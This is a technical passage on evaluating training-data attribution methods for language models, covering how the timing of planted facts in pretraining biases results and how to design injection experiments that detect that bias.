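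They also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different points in a run of 10,000 passes. Removing it around pass 3,000 did the most harm to learning about the cat, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. But they measured the loss only during the removal. They then put the dog back, and the network can fit all eight examples exactly, so the final models probably differed very little. The experiment therefore shows only that the dog's immediate influence changed during training.

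The language-model experiments used Pythia-14M and sorted tokens by their role in the text. Very early in training, training on opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but the effect soon reversed. Influence among tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text began to strengthen around step 128, peaked after about 30,000 steps and then declined. These results are estimates that were not confirmed by retraining Pythia.

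Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues did change the training in a further experiment. They trained a 3-million-parameter model for 15,000 steps and, in separate runs, multiplied the loss on these repeated-pattern tokens by four during different 500-step windows. All the runs had the same initial parameters and data order. Without the extra weight, the model developed induction heads, the attention components that continue repeated patterns, at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed or prevented this. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500 it barely changed the timing, and after step 4,000 it made the heads appear earlier, in some cases by step 5,000.

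That is good causal evidence that the same kind of data can help or harm depending on when it gets more weight, although the result comes from a single initialisation. Induction is also a general skill, and text throughout the data draws on it. There is no obvious stage at which learning an invented town's founding year would be harmful, so the sign changes may not extend to single facts.

Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues point out that a method that adds up influence along the run, such as TracIn, could cancel a text's helpful contribution at one stage against a harmful one at another. The total might still be correct, but it would hide the text's effect at each stage. This problem is more relevant to knowledge that a model builds up from many texts over a long run. A fact planted in one short late stage largely avoids it, which is another reason to expect better attribution results on late facts.

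### Learning rate and optimizer state

Facts planted late are usually trained with a separate learning-rate schedule and an optimizer whose running averages start empty. These differences can improve or worsen an attribution method's result.

A short training stage at a low, nearly constant learning rate favours most methods. Deng and colleagues distinguish errors caused by approximations within a method from errors caused by a mismatch between its formula and the actual training, such as the optimizer, data order or schedule. A method that leaves out the learning rate makes the second kind of error. But if every candidate text had the same learning rate, the omission doesn't change the ranking, so the test can't reveal it. Low rates also keep parameter changes small, which makes linear approximations more accurate.

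Resetting the optimizer can have the opposite effect on methods that use raw gradients. At AdamW's first step after a reset, bias correction makes m̂ equal to the gradient and √v̂ equal to its absolute value. Every parameter with a non-negligible gradient therefore moves by about the full learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. A raw-gradient score does not account for this rescaling and could rank the texts from the first few steps badly. Warmup makes these steps smaller but does not reduce the mismatch between raw gradients and actual updates.

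### The amount of later training

Late-planted facts have little training after them, so more of their effect remains when the experimenter tests the model. This probably inflates results more than any other difference between late-planted facts and knowledge learned early, both because models retain late text better and because methods that follow the whole training run become less accurate over long stretches.

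Weight decay explains only part of the forgetting in Speck and Shepard's runs, as in those of Bordt and colleagues. Weight decay alone would have left about 73% of the update from step 200, so turning it off would probably not make planting facts early work.

The replaced row still had a lasting effect on the parameters. By the end, the altered and ordinary runs were 44% as far apart as two runs with different seeds, and the distance was almost the same for prose and for random characters. An early text can therefore leave a large change in the parameters that is almost unrelated to its content. A method that measured influence by distance in parameter space would give such a text a lot of credit for an answer it hardly affects.

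Saturation works against late facts, and can lower the result of a method that uses the ordinary loss at the final checkpoint.

### Repeated exposure over a long run

A common fact usually appears in many documents spread across pretraining, while a planted fact often has a single source. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents per fact from one to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the recall of EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The measure itself did not cause these drops, because the pool grew in proportion to the number of sources and a random ranking would have scored 0.02 throughout.

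Planting a fact in one document therefore makes a method's result look better than it would for natural knowledge. Adding more documents removes part of this inflation, but in Yu and colleagues' experiment they all belonged to the same fine-tuning stage. The experiment therefore doesn't cover cases where an early mention prepares the model for a later one, or where a late mention restores a fact the model is forgetting.

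Some pretraining runs already contain material for a better test. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers added documents about 100 fictional events to the pretraining data. They held out one group of documents and repeated three others 10, 100 and 1,000 times.

### Training order in a model's activations

Late facts are easier to trace, and the model may also represent them differently. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six successive stages. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases and divided the aliases among the stages. Each stage repeated its questions and answers five times at a constant learning rate, with a fresh optimizer. They then asked the final model about each alias in a form not used in training, and averaged its activations (its internal values while processing the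 question) over the aliases from each stage.

In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay close to a straight line in training order. The researchers drew one axis using the difference between the first and last stages, which guarantees that those two are separated but not that the other four fall in order between them. An axis drawn from only the fifth and sixth stages also put the earlier ones in the right order. A linear classifier distinguished first-stage aliases from last-stage ones with about 90% accuracy on aliases it had not trained on.

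The direction mostly reflects how recently the model saw an alias. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated an earlier stage as a seventh stage, its average moved to the most recent end of the line. But training on one stage for 15 passes instead of five also moved its average that way, so more training can look like more recent training. After 30 further passes over all the data mixed together, the classifier still reached about 63% accuracy, against 50% by chance, even though the model had by then seen every alias equally recently. Matching the two groups on the size of the activations or on the model's confidence did not remove the signal at most token positions.

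These results come from fine-tuning on thousands of similar questions, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the same line would appear in a model trained from scratch. The signal is also much weaker for individual texts. When every alias appeared in two stages, with different questions in each, a classifier identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that weak signal.

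### Could a method detect freshness instead of the fact?

If activations reflect how recently a model learned about an entity, a method that compares activations could match a question about a late-planted town with any late-planted text. Methods that compare gradients might do the same, since gradients depend on activations. This is an inference, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test an attribution method.

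The shortcut could greatly inflate a test score. Suppose a pool contains a million texts, ten of which were planted late, and one of those ten states the fact. A method that ranks the ten planted texts first, in random order, gets a mean reciprocal rank of 0.29 out of 1 without using the fact. Ranking the whole pool at random gives about 0.00001. In FTRACE-TREX and in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, every candidate comes from the same late stage, so the shortcut probably didn't inflate their results. The risk arises when an experimenter mixes planted texts with pretraining data or with texts planted at other steps.

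Other work makes the shortcut plausible but does not demonstrate it. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training text can get a high influence score because it shares a feature with the query that only correlates with the property of interest. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports experiments with false facts, usually planted through 40,000 synthetic documents on a single claim. The resulting bias in the model's activations shrank when there were fewer documents or when unrelated pretraining text was mixed in. Some of what looks like an effect of freshness may therefore come from narrow training, and this effect may be weaker for a fact planted late among ordinary text.

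There is also reason to expect a modest effect. In one analysis by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the two directions that best separated the stage averages held only 1.13% of the variation in activations. A similarity score computed over all directions would mostly reflect other variation, unless the method rescaled the activations to amplify directions with little variation.

*MathaMAGICal* reports the closest observation from an attribution method. In windows that started from fully trained models, web text made up a larger share of the most helpful examples than before, and worked arithmetic examples made up a smaller share. Lee and colleagues attribute the shift to the models having already seen all the arithmetic in those windows but none of the web text. The shift need not be an error in the scores, because new text may really change a model more. The comparison is also between seen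 and unseen text, so it doesn't test the effect of how long ago a model saw a text.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have planted comparable facts at different steps of pretraining and scored attribution methods separately on each group. *MathaMAGICal* comes closest. It runs tests at four stages of learning, but they cover short windows of arithmetic training and include no planted facts. Wei and colleagues' models, which had text inserted in different quarters of training, would suit such a study well. Their data and checkpoints are public, and the researchers randomly chose which texts to insert and how often.

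There is direct evidence that models retain late text better and that recall falls when a fact has more sources. The evidence that late planting inflates the results of attribution methods overall is indirect, because it combines measurements of retention with accuracy tests on other tasks. The freshness shortcut and the effects of a reset optimizer and reality drift on these results are inferences from how the methods work. Nobody has tested whether the ranking of methods on late facts predicts their ranking on early ones.

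For now, a method's success on late-planted facts is good evidence that it can trace data from fine-tuning or the end of pretraining, but weak evidence that it can trace anything earlier. Failure is somewhat more informative about earlier data, because late facts are easier to trace in most respects. The main exception is a method that uses ordinary gradients from the final checkpoint, because saturation can make late facts harder to find than early ones.

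## Running a test with several injection points and checking it for timing bias

Testing whether an attribution method treats early and late text alike requires inserting passages with comparable facts at several steps of one pretraining run, measuring how much each passage affected the final model, and comparing those effects with the method's scores. This experiment is missing from the literature, but research on memorisation has already produced most of what it needs.

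### Choosing the facts and the injection steps

The experimenter invents one pool of facts and assigns them at random to, say, five injection steps and a group left out of training. Without random assignment, the early group might contain the easier facts. Every group should also have the same mix of fact types, because Wei and colleagues found that the Hubble models memorised occupations, email addresses and identification codes to a different degree than other biographical details.

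Injecting facts at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the run would cover most of a learning-rate schedule. Injecting much before 10% is risky, because when Hoyeon Chang and colleagues planted passages in OLMo, the 1-billion-parameter model responded much more erratically at its earliest checkpoint than at later ones. The groups of facts injected early should be larger than those injected late, because the model will probably retain a smaller share of the early facts.

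Only the injected documents should state the facts being tested. Wei and colleagues searched their training data for the text they planned to insert and removed 7,540 matching documents. The questions also need to be worded differently from the injected documents, or a simple word search could find the sources. Yu and colleagues used question formats that did not appear in any of the documents used to teach their invented facts.

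For each question, the method should rank the passages from all the injection steps, a sample of ordinary text from the whole run, and the never-injected passages. Passages injected at the same step as the true source are just as recent, so a method can't single out the source by recency alone. The never-injected passages had no effect on the model, so a method that ranks one of them first for its own question is responding to the wording alone. Step-by-step TracIn can't score these passages because they have no training step.

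### Giving every fact the same exposure

The number of showings and the gap between them should be the same at every injection step, since both affect retention. Ten showings 100 steps apart, as in the OLMo experiment, take up less than 1% of a 100,000-step run, so the learning rate barely changes between the first and last showing. At AdamW's usual setting, a passage's weight in the running average of gradients falls to about 0.5% of its initial value after 50 steps, so showings 100 steps apart hardly overlap in that average.

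A planted passage also displaces some ordinary text, so its effect is measured relative to the text it replaces. Wei and colleagues spliced each passage between two documents, trimmed the sequence back to its usual length, and allowed at most one passage per sequence. This left nearly all the other training data in place.

### Separating the schedule from the position

An experimenter starting from a saved checkpoint should restore the optimizer's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data, so that the model learns the planted facts under the same conditions as the surrounding text. Ordinary training then has to continue to the planned end of the run, because a fact's score soon after injection poorly predicts what the final model retains.

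When the learning rate falls during training, facts injected early and late differ in both their learning rate and the amount of training that follows. Adding a second arm with a constant learning rate separates these two effects, as long as both arms use the same facts, batches and batch size. The OLMo control experiment did not meet this condition because it changed the batch size. A cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak averages 55% of the peak, so a constant rate at that level gives the same total over the run. Facts injected 90% of the way through would then get a learning rate about 4.5 times as high as under the cosine schedule.

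If late facts have a similar advantage in both arms, the falling learning rate is probably not the main cause. If the attribution method shows a timing bias only under the falling schedule, that suggests it handles learning rates wrongly.

### Measuring the effect on the final model

At the end of training, the experimenter asks the model every question and calculates, for each injection step s,

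remaining gain(s) = average log-probability of the right answers for facts injected at s − the same average for never-injected facts

If the average scores are −7.0 for early facts, −5.5 for late facts and −7.4 for never-injected facts, subtracting the never-injected average leaves gains of 0.4 and 1.9. Lesci and colleagues prove that this kind of simple difference is unbiased when the assignment is random, though their difference-in-differences method is usually less noisy. The never-injected facts are essential because the model may learn the general style of the planted passages as well as their facts. Learning the style also raises the scores of the never-injected facts, so the subtraction cancels out its effect.

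The experimenter can also check the groups before injection. Facts that haven't been injected yet should score about the same as those that never will be. A clear gap would suggest an unlucky assignment or a leak in the data.

Log-probability is a more sensitive measure than exact recall. In one of Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models, four repetitions of a Wikipedia passage detectably lowered the loss, but a test of exact reproduction showed no difference until 16 repetitions.

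The remaining gain measures what the model has retained, but attribution scores should be judged against the removal effect. Measuring that effect takes one replay per injection step, with the facts planted at that step left out. For the five steps above, the replays take 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.5 times the compute of the original run. One replay estimates the effect of every passage in its group, as long as the passages affect only their own questions.

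The answers about never-injected facts should barely change between the original run and a replay, so any change in them gives a rough estimate of the noise. Some of it comes from the hardware. Deng and colleagues point out that rounding and small differences in the order of GPU calculations affect both retraining and attribution scores, although these errors were relatively small in their tests. If replays of the full model take too much compute, the experimenter can run the whole test on a smaller one. Matlin and colleagues likewise recommend retraining small models to separate an attribution method's errors from a wrong idea about the data.

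### Ranking within a step and comparing across steps

The removal effects allow two separate checks on the method. One is how well it ranks passages within a single injection step, measured by the correlation between its scores and the removal effects there. The other is whether its scores mean the same thing at different steps. For that, the experimenter calculates

credit ratio(s) = average score at step s / average removal effect at step s

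and compares it across steps. The units don't matter, because a method without timing bias has the same ratio everywhere. If the average removal effect at some step is too close to zero for a stable ratio, the scores there should be close to those of the never-injected passages.

The table shows two invented methods.

| Quantity | Early facts | Late facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average removal effect | 0.10 | 0.30 |
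| Method A, average score | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Method A, correlation within the step | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Method B, average score | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Method B, correlation within the step | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Method A ranks passages equally well at both steps, but it has a timing bias because its credit ratio is 1 for early facts and 3 for late ones. Method B gives each group the right credit on average, but it is much noisier for early facts and would probably find fewer early sources too. Better averaging might fix Method B's noise, but it can't fix Method A's bias.

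Deng and colleagues report correlations within training steps. These can't reveal Method A's problem, because multiplying every score at a step by the same factor doesn't change the ranking within that step.

Noise in the removal effects can also make a method look worse on early facts. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* gives the relation

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

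where λ is the variance of the retraining noise divided by the variance of the real effects, and R is the number of retrainings averaged together. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 at both steps and the noise is the same, but the real effects vary much less among early facts, so that λ is 2 for early facts and 0.25 for late ones. With one retraining, the measured correlations are 0.46 and 0.72, which looks like a loss of accuracy on early facts.

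The paper corrects for this by estimating the noise variance from repeated retrainings and subtracting it. Two retrainings per training set were enough in its experiments on images and text. In an injection test, the experimenter could repeat the runs with and without each group, putting the ordinary text in a different order but keeping the injection steps fixed.

### Comparing facts that the model retained

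Without removal effects, the experimenter can still separate the facts the model retained from those it did not. In a made-up example, an experimenter plants 100 facts early in training and 100 late, and counts a fact as found if the method ranks its source first.

| | Early facts | Late facts |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 100 |
| Retained by the final model | 20 | 80 |
| Retained and found | 12 | 48 |
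| Not retained but found | 16 | 4 |
| Found in total | 28 | 52 |

The method finds 28% of the early facts and 52% of the late ones, but it has no timing bias. In both groups, it finds 60% of retained facts and 20% of unretained ones. The overall rates differ only because the model retained more of the late facts. The method may find the sources of unretained facts through similar wording or through a trace too weak to count as retention.

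If the attribution method found only 6 of the 20 retained early facts, its success rate would be 30%, compared with 60% for the retained late facts, which is a timing bias. But a sample of 20 gives an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. The experimenter would have to plant 400 early facts for the model to retain 80 at the same rate.

The cutoff for retention can create a false difference between early and late facts. Suppose a fact counts as retained when its answer gets a higher log-probability than 95% of the answers about never-injected facts. About 5% of completely forgotten facts then pass by chance. About four of the 20 early facts that pass would be forgotten ones, compared with about one of the 80 late facts that pass. A method that finds 60% of truly retained facts and 20% of forgotten ones would then seem to find 52% of retained facts in the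 early group and 60% in the late group.

Comparing only retained facts can also mean comparing unlike groups. The few early facts that survive a long run may have distinctive names or wording that make them easier to retain and their sources easier to find. Suppose 20 of every 100 facts are distinctive, and the method finds the sources of 90% of these and 50% of the others, regardless of when the model saw them. If only the distinctive early facts survive, the method finds sources for 90% of the retained early facts. If the 80 retained late facts include 20 distinctive and 60 ordinary ones, it finds sources for 48 of them, or 60%. The method then appears to favour early facts, although it ignores timing. The same kind of selection could also hide a real bias towards late facts.

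A second run that swaps the early and late facts reduces this problem. The experimenter can then compare the method's results for the same facts in both positions, using only facts that the model retained both times. Retained facts can still differ in how strongly they are retained, so matching them on the size of the remaining gain or removal effect is better than using a yes-or-no cutoff.

### Signs of timing bias

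Some warning signs show up even without replays.

- Scores rise or fall with the training step for text that has nothing to do with the question. To check, the experimenter can score random ordinary passages from each part of the run against questions about never-injected facts. Nishida and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts per checkpoint interval for a similar curve of their own measure. A trend could be real, since late text may affect all answers more, but replaying the run without a few early or late batches would help to tell.
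- The comparison between early and late facts changes with the choice of checkpoints. The real effects on the final model don't depend on which checkpoints the experimenter uses. Averaging over more checkpoints can reduce random variation in the scores, but if late facts score higher with one half of the checkpoints and early facts with the other half, the method is probably responding to the state of the model at those checkpoints.
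- The method succeeds only on late facts. This is a bad sign if it misses early facts that the model retained equally well.
- When the method gets an early fact wrong, the texts it ranks above the true source come mostly from late injection steps. The same pattern for never-injected facts, which have no source in the training data, would strengthen the suspicion.

### Placing many experiments in one run

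A full pretraining run is expensive to use for only one injection test. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) placed ten experiments in a single run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 210 billion tokens, 1.8% of which they changed for the experiments. Training took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs. They compared this model with one that had the same starting parameters, learning rates and batches, apart from the experiments. Loss on held-out text was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without them, and accuracy on held-out benchmark questions was 55.15% with them and 55.51% without.

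The learning rate was nearly constant for the first 90,000 steps and then fell to zero over the last 10,000. That suits an injection test, because facts planted at most points in the run would get about the same learning rate. One of the ten experiments already suggests an effect of timing. Bordt and Pawelczyk added random noise to the input embeddings of some training texts and used gradients to test whether they could detect a trace of it. Noise added later in training was easier to detect, which they interpret as recency bias in learning. Because the test relies on gradients, it doesn't show how much more the later texts affected the model's answers.

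In another of their experiments, a program measured every 1,000 steps how well the model knew certain invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later data. This is a good way to find out how many times a model needs to see a fact, but it would need changing for a timing comparison, because facts that the model forgot faster would appear more often.

Several experiments can share a training run only if they don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whichever of the others are in the run. To test this in advance, they take a checkpoint, train it briefly with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment, and measure the outcomes of all the experiments. On standard benchmarks, the test detected an expected overlap between two related sets of science questions, with training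 on the answers to ARC-Easy raising accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. The test found no significant effects between their own experiments, although it was unsuitable for one of the ten.

They advise particular care when two experiments target similar behaviour. The groups in an injection test do, since they differ mainly in when the model sees them. Early passages could teach the model a format that makes late passages easier to learn, and the never-injected facts wouldn't correct for this because they have no passages to learn from. The experimenter could use the same test to see whether training on one group changes the answers about another, but a brief test can miss interactions that build up over a long run. An additional full run with only the late group is a stronger check. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they trained three models, each with only one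 type of inserted text, and the results closely matched those from the model with all the types.

### Suites with several data orders

Researchers who can't afford pretraining can use public models trained on the same text in different orders. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia suite to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The checkpoints and the shuffled training data are public. A document that states a rare fact may come up at step 12,000 in one run and step 120,000 in another, so researchers can compare the same document at different positions.

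These models contain no planted facts, so the experimenter has to find naturally occurring facts that few documents state. The runs also differ in more than timing. In the main suite, each seed changes both the starting parameters and the data order, although Nishida and colleagues used additional 160-million-parameter runs that vary the two separately. The training program packs documents into sequences after shuffling, so a document also has different neighbours in each run.

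Differences between seeds make comparisons of single facts unreliable. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the final models' agreement with the seed-0 model of the same size was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in loss and unusual final accuracy, so an experimenter should report results with and without them. Averaging over many documents can separate the effect of a document's content from the effect of its position, but it can't separate the effect of position from that of the learning rate, as with the original Pythia models.
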